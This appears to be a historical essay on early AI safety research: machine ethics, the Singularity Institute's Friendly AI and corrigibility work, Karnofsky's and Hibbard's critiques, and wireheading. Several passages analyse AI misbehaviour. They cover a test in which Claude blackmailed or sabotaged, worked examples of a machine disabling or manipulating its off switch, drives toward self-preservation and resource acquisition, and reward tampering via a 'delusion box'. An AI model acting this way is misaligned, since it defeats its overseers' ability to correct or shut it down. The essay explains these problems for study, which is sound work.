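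Muehlhauser and Helm drew on philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They recommended starting from ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. That would avoid the need to write down a finished moral code, but it leaves open how a machine could work out those preferences and whether they would agree from person to person.

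Other critics thought machine ethics was too ambitious. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, wanted to keep robots away from moral decisions. According to Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), one of her reasons was that robots do not understand the complicated background to human situations and seem unlikely to start soon. Language models have weakened that reason, since they can discuss such background at length, but a machine that can discuss a situation may still handle it badly.

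In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, two ethicists of technology, reviewed the usual reasons for building moral machines and found none of them convincing. They argued that a machine that might hurt someone needs to be safe, but does not need moral reasoning for that. Their conclusion is close to that of Yampolskiy and Fox, although van Wynsberghe and Robbins were thinking of present-day robots, not superintelligence.

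The Andersons and several other researchers published a joint reply. They disagreed about which reasons justified the work, but all thought it valuable. Tolmeijer and colleagues responded to a related proposal that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. They pointed out that doing nothing is also a moral choice, and that keeping self-driving cars off the road would mean accepting accidents the cars could have prevented.

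Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger case when a machine is simple, because engineers can make it safe by limiting what it does. Their case is weaker for a general assistant that millions of people consult about illness, money and family disputes. Nobody can list in advance every situation it will face, so its designers need to give it some way to weigh competing considerations.

### Machine ethics and language models

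Language models have brought machine ethics and alignment together. The 2025 survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* uses the old name "machine ethics" for a section on the values that language models express. It reports a finding by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that models trained on human feedback can correct some of their own moral mistakes if instructed to.

The questions are also familiar. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts and reasons that people and models give on 500 moral problems. If a person and a model reach the same verdict for different reasons, they may disagree on a new case. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry that existing tests may miss the reasoning a model needs when people use it as a moral adviser. The University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a *Nature* paper in which Google DeepMind researchers and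 one of the university's philosophers argue that current tests do not prove moral competence. They want better evidence before anyone lets a model help decide, for example, who receives an organ transplant.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows how moral advice can bear on control. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's language models, in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

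The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts. The model also did better on a broader check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

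MedEthEx also advised on other people's dilemmas, and the Andersons had also insisted that a machine needs reasons as well as right answers. Kutasov and colleagues began with a failure they had found in their own models, so they probably didn't get these ideas from the Andersons. An important difference is that anyone can read MedEthEx's four conditions and check all 18 cases, while researchers have to use tests to infer the principle that Claude learned.

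Because the two subjects met so late, machine ethics could conceivably have grown into AI safety by itself. It had university researchers, a presence in AAAI and a reason to care about how machines learn values. But much of its concern about control came from outside. Vishwanath and colleagues count as machine ethics a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and later work by Dan Hendrycks, who went on to found the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks also led the team that made the collection of moral problems from which *Agreement Is Not Alignment* drew its 500. The bibliography by Vishwanath and colleagues also lists the sponsors of a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society where machine ethicists presented work. AI safety was already a field by then, and the sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and DeepMind's ethics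 group.

Left to themselves, machine ethicists would most likely have kept working on bounded dilemmas until more capable learning systems forced them to address the question of control. They could then have contributed conferences, a vocabulary and some experienced researchers. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues still treated that question as outside their field. They excluded "Friendly AI" from their search terms because they considered it theoretical, and they credited the term to Yampolskiy instead of Yudkowsky.

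## The Singularity Institute's research from 2000 to 2014

The Singularity Institute focused on superintelligence from the start, whereas machine ethicists started with small dilemmas and mostly left superintelligence for later. The Institute's founders wanted to build a superintelligent machine, and its research on controlling one grew out of that plan.

### From building a superintelligence to worrying about one

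Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, tracks how the Institute described its purpose in its yearly tax filings. From 2000 to 2006, the stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had been preparing for this since at least 1998, when he published a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI". In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help with the work, but canceled it in 2003.

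Yudkowsky at first expected a very intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He later called this his "naturalistic awakening". Burden reports that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

The Institute itself changed more gradually. In 2007 its stated purpose became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and encouraging a wider research community. A year later it was still paying for an attempt to build a general intelligence, helping to fund the start of Ben Goertzel's OpenCog. It gave Goertzel the title of director of research, but he recalled in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar took over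 in 2009, and Goertzel gave up the title in 2010.

In early 2011 the Institute had still not ruled out building an AI itself. In an interview that February, its staff told Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year (Karnofsky 2011).

The Institute turned from building general intelligence to safety in stages. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by about 2003, and the Institute stopped backing attempts to build general intelligence around 2010. From 2013, its filings mentioned creating a superintelligence only with the qualifier "as necessary".

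### *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001

Yudkowsky's first long account of how to design a safe machine was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which runs to nearly 280 pages. He thought a machine that could make plans in the real world might soon advance far beyond its makers, so he ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false. He also advised designers to assume they could not restrain it by force, which left only its goals as a way to make it safe.

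To show what a good goal would look like, he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. If a Dexter programs a machine to keep cars on the right and the left is actually safer, the machine will repeat the Dexter's mistake. If the machine is instead given the goal of reducing accidents, it can use the accident figures to choose a side.

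Yudkowsky wanted to extend this to morality in general. A perfectly Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had described it wrongly, and ideally even if all of them had. The AI would treat its idea of Friendliness as provisional and revise it as it learned more, including from its programmers.

A machine needs some standard to correct a moral mistake that all its programmers share, and moral aims have no equivalent of accident figures. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine could study how the programmers had come to their moral views and repair the errors in that process, but someone still has to define what counts as an error.

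A programmer close to building a general intelligence could have used the treatise as a checklist, but nobody was close, and other readers could test very little of it. Yudkowsky named particular failures, such as "subgoal stomp", in which a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve, and proposed a "flight recorder" for the machine's hardware. Goertzel and Eric Drexler supplied admiring quotations for the opening pages. In a chapter on policy, Yudkowsky rated possible responses to the danger. He gave a minus sign to regulation and to Bill Joy's relinquishment, and a plus sign to selective support for some projects.

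### Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The superintelligence should act only where those improved wishes agree.

In his simplest illustration, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that hands him box B goes against his instruction but gives him what he wants, and it corrects only a mistake of fact. Working out what Fred would want after years of learning and reflection is much harder, because his values might change too, and he might not recognize the result as his own wish.

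Burden points out that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement humanity would need. People might also grow further apart as they learned more, which would leave the machine with little to do. Goertzel called the idea "very science-fictional and incredibly infeasible", though he proposed a variant of his own. Yudkowsky intended it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. Philosophers could work on it, since they had long discussed what an ideally informed person would want, but programmers had nothing to implement. Eight years later, Muehlhauser and Helm were still recommending ideal preferences as a promising approach, so the Institute had made little progress turning the idea into a method.

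### Two chapters and a chess robot, 2008

Yudkowsky reached academic readers with two chapters in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote them in 2005, but the book did not appear until 2008. In one chapter, he reviewed psychological experiments on how people misjudge risks. In the other, on AI, he distinguished technical failure, in which a machine doesn't work the way its makers think, from philosophical failure, in which it works as they intended but they intended the wrong thing.

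Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The story is probably a legend, but neural networks do make this kind of mistake, and a researcher could have studied it in 2008 with an ordinary computer. The Institute did not pursue such experiments.

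The other important work of that year came from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois and ran a small company in California. His paper "The Basic AI Drives" opens with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The argument goes like this:

1. The robot chooses whatever action it expects to lead to the most success at chess.
2. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that.
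3. If someone changes its goal to checkers, it will also play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
4. More computers, more energy and better software would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them.

The argument doesn't depend on chess, and it doesn't require the robot to fear death or want power. Omohundro added that such a machine would tend to make itself more rational. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pay a little for each trade and end up with what it started with, so it would gain by removing the inconsistency.

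The argument depends on its first step, which assumes a machine that considers all the ways it could affect the world and picks the best by one standard. It doesn't apply to a chess program on a phone, which chooses only among legal moves and whose calculations don't include the phone's off switch. Burden notes that people don't obviously behave like the machine in the argument, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

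Omohundro was not on the Institute's staff, but he spoke at its 2007 conference, served as one of its advisers, and thanked Yudkowsky in the paper. The reasoning came from standard economic theory about rational choice, so he could plausibly have reached it by himself.

### Decision theory and self-trust

By 2011, according to staff who spoke with Karnofsky, the Institute's main theoretical question was how a machine could keep rewriting its own program without changing its ultimate goals. Two lines of research developed around this question.

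The first was decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Researchers at the Institute were especially interested in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor puts two boxes in front of someone, an open one holding $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under the standard theory, causal decision theory, the person should take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already inside.

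If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take both boxes average $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000), while people who take only the closed box average $990,000. Defenders of the standard theory answer that the predictor is rewarding irrational people, and that someone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds.

Philosophers had been arguing since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, in which a person faces a choice that someone else has already predicted. The problem matters more for computer programs, because a program that can read another's code can predict what it will do. A machine that expected to meet such programs might also replace its own decision rule with one that got better results, and designers who had studied only the original rule would no longer know how the machine would behave. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and Yudkowsky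 each proposed a new decision theory around 2009 and 2010. Under both theories, roughly, a machine should choose as if it were deciding what every copy or simulation of its reasoning would do. Anyone could test such a theory by inventing a new puzzle and checking whether the theory gave a bad answer. This work did not require a real AI system, and it offered little guidance on how to build one.

The second line of research asked how a machine could trust its successors. Suppose a machine must prove that an improved version of itself is safe before switching it on. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one must establish that those proofs are reliable. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, because it implies that no consistent system of ordinary mathematics can prove that everything it proves is true. The machine could approve a successor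 that reasoned with a weaker system, but the next generation would need a weaker one still.

The Institute's first mathematics workshop, in November 2012, produced a partial result on a related barrier. A formal system can't define exactly which of its own statements are true, but it can describe, to any desired precision, the probabilities it assigns to them. Paul Christiano, a computer science student at Berkeley, was still developing this work a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

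### Why an off switch is hard to value

The clearest problem to come out of the Institute was that of the off switch. A small example shows why it is hard.

Suppose a machine runs a factory and scores 10 for a full day's work. The operators have noticed something odd, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will switch it off before it starts. The machine can leave the switch alone, disable it, or do something alarming to make sure they press it. Either kind of tampering lowers its score by 1. Let *s* be the score the designers give it for being switched off.

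- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *s*, or 5 + *s*/2.
- If it disables the switch, it gets 10 − 1 = 9.
- If it provokes the operators, it gets *s* − 1.

| Score for being switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Provoke the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

With a score of 0 the machine resists shutdown, and with a score of 20 it gets itself switched off. Any score between 8 and 12 works here, but the safe range depends on how much the machine loses by tampering. If it loses *c*, the range runs from 10 − 2*c* to 10 + 2*c*. A machine clever enough to lose only 0.1 by tampering will leave the switch alone only if the score *s* is between 9.8 and 10.2. The designers would have to know almost exactly what the day's work was worth to the machine, and that changes with every new order or breakdown.

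They could instead have the machine set *s* itself, to the score it expects if nobody presses the switch. It would then be indifferent to being switched off, but it could also raise *s* by taking risks. For example, a reckless plan might have a 10 percent chance of a result worth 30 and a 90 percent chance of wrecking the factory, which is worth −20. On average the plan is worth 3 − 18 = −15. But if the machine gets the operators to press the switch every time the plan fails, the switch goes unpressed only when the plan succeeds. The machine then expects 30 if nobody presses, so being switched off also counts as 30. Provoking the operators lowers the score by 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the plan fails, so the plan scores 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 29 = 29.1, compared with 10 for ordinary work.

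Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analyzed problems of this kind in "Corrigibility", a 2014 paper. They wanted a machine that would shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause the shutdown order, build only machines that behave the same way, and otherwise do its job. No formula they examined met all these conditions, but other researchers could propose a new one and check it against the list. None of the outside warnings had made that possible.

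In December 2014 Soares and Fallenstein put this and the earlier problems into one technical agenda. Its three parts were designing machines whose reasoning people can rely on, making them tolerate their designers' mistakes, and teaching them what people value. One of the problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. A 10 percent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is 7 seems sensible to someone who hasn't computed it, but standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1.

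Scott Garrabrant and colleagues solved a version of this problem in "Logical Induction" in 2016, but their method was far too slow for practical use. Yudkowsky was not the lead author of that paper, the corrigibility paper or the agenda, so by then others were continuing the work.

### Readers, conferences and donors

For more than a decade, the Institute relied mostly on activities other than research to keep going. From February 2000, Yudkowsky argued on the SL4 mailing list with supporters and with critics such as Bill Hibbard. In April 2003 he told the list's members that the Institute needed an executive director and extremely bright programmers. He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

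The book became a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the posts to start the forum LessWrong. The Institute's review of that year described LessWrong as a key place to recruit, and many participants in its new visiting fellows program had first heard of the Institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which later brought in several of the larger donors.

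The visiting fellows lived and worked with the staff for a few months at a time. They received room and board, plus $1,500 a month in early 2011. The program cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

The Institute also held a conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the Summit, which also helped interest the physicist Max Tegmark in AI risk before he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The Summit began charging for admission in 2008 and made a surplus by 2010. At the end of 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology. Joshua Fox, who later criticized machine ethics with Roman Yampolskiy, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the Institute.

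In 2011 a prospective donor went through eight years of the Institute's tax filings and published the results as *SIAI*, the Institute's initials at the time. The Institute had ended 2004 with only about $32,000. Its income rose sharply in 2006, after Thiel offered to match $100,000 in donations. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors gave $323,000 between them. At the end of 2010, Jaan Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. According to the Institute's staff, Tallinn had first spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas.

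Nearly all the individual major donors named in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their money in software or cryptocurrency. The Institute depended heavily on a few of them. In the year before Karnofsky's interview, Thiel gave $250,000 out of a total of $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel appears to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, but by then the Institute had other supporters.

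The Institute also survived a theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of its 2009 budget. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered in November of that year that the money was missing. The Institute hired her as chief compliance officer the next month and promoted her to chief operating officer in April 2010.

The figures below for 2010 onward come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2009 figures are the gross receipts that Willey Labenz reported and the budget.

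| Year | Income | Spending | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | $541,080 | One mathematical paper |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | Visiting fellows' work on decision theory |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | First mathematics workshop |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | Five mathematics workshops |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | One workshop, the off-switch paper and the technical agenda |

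Spending fell by almost half in 2013, probably in large part because the Institute no longer had to pay for the Summit.

### How much was technical before 2012

The Institute pursued a sustained research agenda from 2000 onward, but its work before 2012 was mostly not technical.

In 2009, a productive year for the Institute, its staff and fellows wrote five papers and gave five talks. Most dealt with forecasting, arms control or machine ethics. Only one paper, by visiting fellow Peter de Blanc, was mathematical. He showed that if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, an ideal machine that considers every computable possibility can't calculate the expected value of any plan. This is because very unlikely hypotheses can involve rewards so large that the sum used to calculate expected value doesn't converge.

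The February 2011 interview describes the whole staff's work. Yudkowsky, who earned about $80,000, was writing two popular books on rationality. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic publications. De Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference, and the visiting fellows were thinking about decision theory, models of friendliness and why nobody has found aliens. Perhaps a third of these people were doing technical work, and most of those were temporary.

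The Singularity Institute's written research program, *Research Areas* (2011), listed as its first subject a mathematical theory of "ethical general intelligence" that would build on work by Marcus Hutter and others. But nobody on the staff appears to have been working on it full time. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky later helped start, understood that the Institute had spent its early years mainly describing and publicizing the problem, and had made technical research its main activity only in 2013.

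In October 2013 the list of problems was still mostly in Yudkowsky's head. He told visitors that month that he needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Until someone wrote them down, an outsider who wanted to help had to move to Berkeley or spend months reading a forum. Through the 2000s the Institute had sustained attention to one question, with occasional technical work. That still set it apart from Joy, Rees and de Garis, because people were already discussing the problem when mathematicians arrived to work on it.

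### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had been inside the Institute, and his criticism of 2010 was friendly. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. He rejected what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a design for proving it safe will very probably kill everyone. He could not find a clear argument for this anywhere in its writings, so he put one together himself:

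1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something that has no respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very quickly, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it friendly, the result will probably have no place for people.

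Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values had changed constantly and were fairly robust, and that machines would approach human intelligence gradually enough for people to study them. He also doubted a proof of safety was possible. A proof requires an exact statement of the goal, and nobody can define "friendly" exactly. It also relies on assumptions about the physical world that may turn out to be false. He recommended building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying their behavior to decide what to do next.

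The Institute replied that Goertzel had taken it too literally on proof. Luke Muehlhauser, its director from late 2011, wrote on its blog in 2013 that proofs can increase confidence in a system but can't guarantee that it is safe. Goertzel had also speculated that great intelligence might bring empathy. The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine with any level of skill at prediction and planning could have almost any goal.

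Goertzel was right that the argument needed a careful public statement, which it didn't get until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. He was also right that researchers would learn much from weaker systems, since most safety research now consists of experiments on them. But his plan works only if the dangerous behavior shows up while the machines are still weak, and he gave no strong reason to expect that. Nor did he give a strong reason for his confidence that values are robust. Human values have changed over the centuries in people who shared much the same brains and bodies, and a machine need not have a human brain or body.

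### Karnofsky's review of 2012

The most damaging criticism came from Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it. He made three objections to the Institute's reasoning.

First, he thought its plan was dangerous even if the Institute carried it out as intended. He imagined the Institute had built a superintelligence with a supposedly Friendly goal, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

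Second, he accused the Institute of ignoring the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He argued that a very intelligent program could answer any question the same way, by working out the best action and explaining it to a person. Such a program would have no goal of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. He observed that Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals, which assumed the point in dispute.

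Third, he thought the Institute's scenario required too many things to happen in one particular way. Less general programs might first change the world so much that the Institute's theory would no longer apply. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organization. Its staff published little for their number and spent most of their time on other things. They claimed special insight into rationality but had few achievements to support the claim, and he considered the theft a major failure of management. He concluded that donors would do more for the Institute's mission by withholding money. But he called reducing extinction risks a promising cause and suggested that donors set money aside for better organizations.

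Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was undergoing "comprehensive changes". When he later defended the Institute's record, his main examples were Yudkowsky's essays, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit, none of which was technical research.

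Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools by pointing out that a driver can judge a route by how long it takes, but nobody could check every side effect of a plan to cure a disease or reorganize an economy. A program that left the harmful effects out of its summary could do great damage without trying to deceive anyone. To know which effects to mention, it would need to know what people care about, which is most of the problem Friendly AI was supposed to solve.

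Events have since supported parts of both positions. Early language models were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they only produced text for a person to read, and researchers could experiment on them as he had hoped. Developers then connected them to software and let them act, because an assistant is more useful if it can do the work itself. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might choose agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy would be security measures against reckless builders, not a theory of Friendliness, which those builders would ignore. The theory the Institute had in mind in 2012 has had little direct use in training today's systems, but it still matters which goals those systems have.

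His organization, Open Philanthropy, eventually became one of the Institute's largest donors. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the Institute's technical research. It gave another $3.75 million in 2017, partly because an outside machine learning expert had written a very positive review of "Logical Induction".

### From research to advocacy

The Institute's period of publishing mathematics was short. In 2016 the Institute, by then called MIRI, announced a second agenda aimed at machine learning, but it set most of that work aside within a year, after two of the researchers left. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private because it feared they could help others build dangerous systems. By December 2020 it was reporting that its newer lines of research had progressed slowly and that it needed to change course.

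By 2021 MIRI no longer lacked money. Two cryptocurrency donors gave it almost $20 million that year, about forty times its entire 2009 budget. But Yudkowsky had come to believe that nobody would solve alignment in time. He published a long list of his reasons, "AGI Ruin", in June 2022, and in 2023 he called for governments to shut down the development of advanced AI. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities at the start of 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt.

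This is close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky marked with a minus sign in 2001. MIRI's official purpose has hardly changed, however. Its *Form 990* (2025) still states that purpose as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", wording that dates from 2013.

In 2024 MIRI spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million, and it earned slightly more from investments than it received in donations. It ended the year with $15.2 million, enough to cover about three more years of such losses. By the winter of 2025–26 it was asking the public for money again, and its main recent work was the book and research on how governments could enforce a halt.

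## Which differences explain what lasted

The Singularity Institute kept people working for years on how to control a superintelligence, which none of the outside warnings had done by themselves. The table below briefly answers the five questions for each case. Answers refer to work on keeping control of intelligent machines unless they name another subject.

| | Joy | Rees | De Garis | Machine ethics | Singularity Institute |
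|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable problem | None | None in the book | None, since he thought control impossible | Yes, small moral dilemmas | Vague at first, precise from about 2012 |
| Full-time work | None on AI | From 2015, at the Cambridge center | On building brains | Yes, in universities | Yes, from the start |
| Steady money | None for AI | From 2012, for several kinds of risk | For building brains, with interruptions | Salaries and some public grants | Little until 2006, then a few large donors |
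| Place to publish or argue | Magazines and panels | Books and lectures, later the center | Lectures, a book, engineering conferences | Symposia, journals, edited books | Its own lists and forum, academic outlets later |
| Successors | None on AI | Yes, mostly on other risks | None on the warning | Yes | Yes |

Machine ethics and the Singularity Institute both lasted, but only the Institute made control its subject. We therefore need to explain both why some work continued and why so little of it was about control. Machine ethicists were aware that people feared machines. The organizers of the 2005 symposium suggested, in the description AAAI published, that autonomous machines without ethics might be "at the root of all fear concerning machine intelligence". They thought their field was the key to easing that fear. They set out to agree on common goals and research agendas, and the agendas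 they settled on suited small programs.

The row on successors explains less than it seems to. Having successors is part of the definition of a research program, so it is nearly circular to say that the Institute lasted because it had them.

### Six explanations and their exceptions

Joy gave AI researchers no problem to work on, and this is the most obvious reason no AI research followed his essay. But the Institute continued for more than a decade without writing down most of its open problems. A clear problem lets strangers join in, and the lack of one probably kept the Institute small, but a few committed people carried on anyway. A clear problem also doesn't keep researchers on a particular subject. Machine ethicists had good problems from the beginning and ended up working on subjects far removed from superintelligence.

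Joy also asked for restraint, which requires inspectors and treaties more than researchers. But de Garis thought it was too early to stop, and he left nobody working on his warning either. The Institute did not rule out restraint. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, proposed persuading leading AI researchers to hold back, citing Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience. He also wondered whether governments might treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that this could start an arms race.

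Rees feared engineered viruses more than computers, and the center he co-founded studied several dangers. His priorities help explain what its staff worked on, but not why de Garis, who feared artilects above everything else, had even less effect on research.

Careers also mattered, mainly when they left no room for work on the subject. Joy became a venture capitalist and Rees ran the Royal Society, while Yudkowsky had no profession to return to. Machine ethicists had careers too, but their research was part of their jobs. A philosopher or computer scientist can get credit at work for publishing a paper on medical dilemmas. Joy could not expect similar credit at Sun for studying robots that might exist in 2030.

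The Institute's history is the best evidence that donors and a community mattered. But machine ethics lasted without wealthy patrons or a devoted readership, because universities paid the salaries and conferences supplied an audience. Large donations also came too late to explain how the Institute survived its first years.

Finally, AI may have been too weak for anyone to study the danger. Rees's case fits this explanation well, since he took machines more seriously as they improved. The Institute is evidence against it, since it began when AI was weak and lasted. Weak AI still limited what the Institute's staff could do, and helps explain why they produced philosophy and mathematics instead of experiments. It may even have helped them, because methods built around the AI of 2005 might have become useless once deep learning took over.

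### Bill Hibbard's proposals

Bill Hibbard made a technical proposal for controlling a superintelligence, but no organization existed to pursue it. None of the other five cases has this combination. Hibbard developed software for visualizing scientific data, and he had been thinking about very intelligent machines since taking a course on AI in 1969.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page magazine column, agreed with Joy that the machines would be dangerous. He did not think voters would ever ban them, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He wanted regulations like those for cars and household chemicals, which would require intelligent machines to love all humans. He proposed to build that love in as follows:

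1. Simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers hard-wire what those machines have learned into more intelligent machines, as their basic values.
3. The intelligent machines learn to predict human happiness and to act in ways that increase it.

Hibbard himself saw that the deaths of unhappy people might help a machine maximize average happiness, so he wanted it to value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

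Yudkowsky saw another flaw in Hibbard's proposal. He argued that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and returned to the proposal in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would be at least as good as people at telling humans from dolls and drawings. This is true, but it doesn't fix the 2001 design, in which simple machines determine what counts as happiness before the intelligent one exists. The intelligent machine could tell a person from a drawing and still have no reason to act on the difference. Hibbard later proposed that machines should keep relearning how to recognize people and their emotions. Then, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he withdrew the idea because of a different flaw, which was that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction could change the people to make them easier to satisfy.

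He was meanwhile one of the Institute's most persistent critics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid" and "good", on which their design rules depended. He also pointed out that only a mature superintelligence could work out what the Institute meant by friendliness, so the machine's values would be undefined while it was still learning. His main objection was political. He argued that the most dangerous machines would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, and would pursue profit or power unless the public forced their owners to choose otherwise.

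After the Institute adopted coherent extrapolated volition, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) granted that the change had removed the undefined words. But he doubted that humanity's improved wishes would converge. If they did not, the Institute's machine would decline to create a superintelligence, and he asked what would stop somebody else from creating one. He also thought the Institute very unlikely to beat Google, Microsoft or the Defense Department to advanced AI. He was right about that, since large companies now build the leading systems.

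The 2003 critique started a lively argument on the SL4 list, and the Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, which he did. His readers understood the subject as well as anyone then did, but they debated his proposal without developing it.

### The delusion box

Hibbard's most useful technical work came a decade later, in response to a problem that others had stated precisely. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving a machine a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its observations. They argued that a machine trained on rewards would use the box to show itself the highest reward all the time. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains.

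Let *p* be the probability the machine assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least *p*, because a working box gives a reward of 1. Honest work has an expected reward of at most *rp* + (1 − *p*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. With *r* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.5, honest work could be worth up to 0.8 and the box as little as 0.5. If the machine explores and becomes 90 percent sure that the box exists, honest work is worth at most 0.64 and the box at least 0.9. The machine is certain to prefer the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 71 percent when *r* is 0.6.

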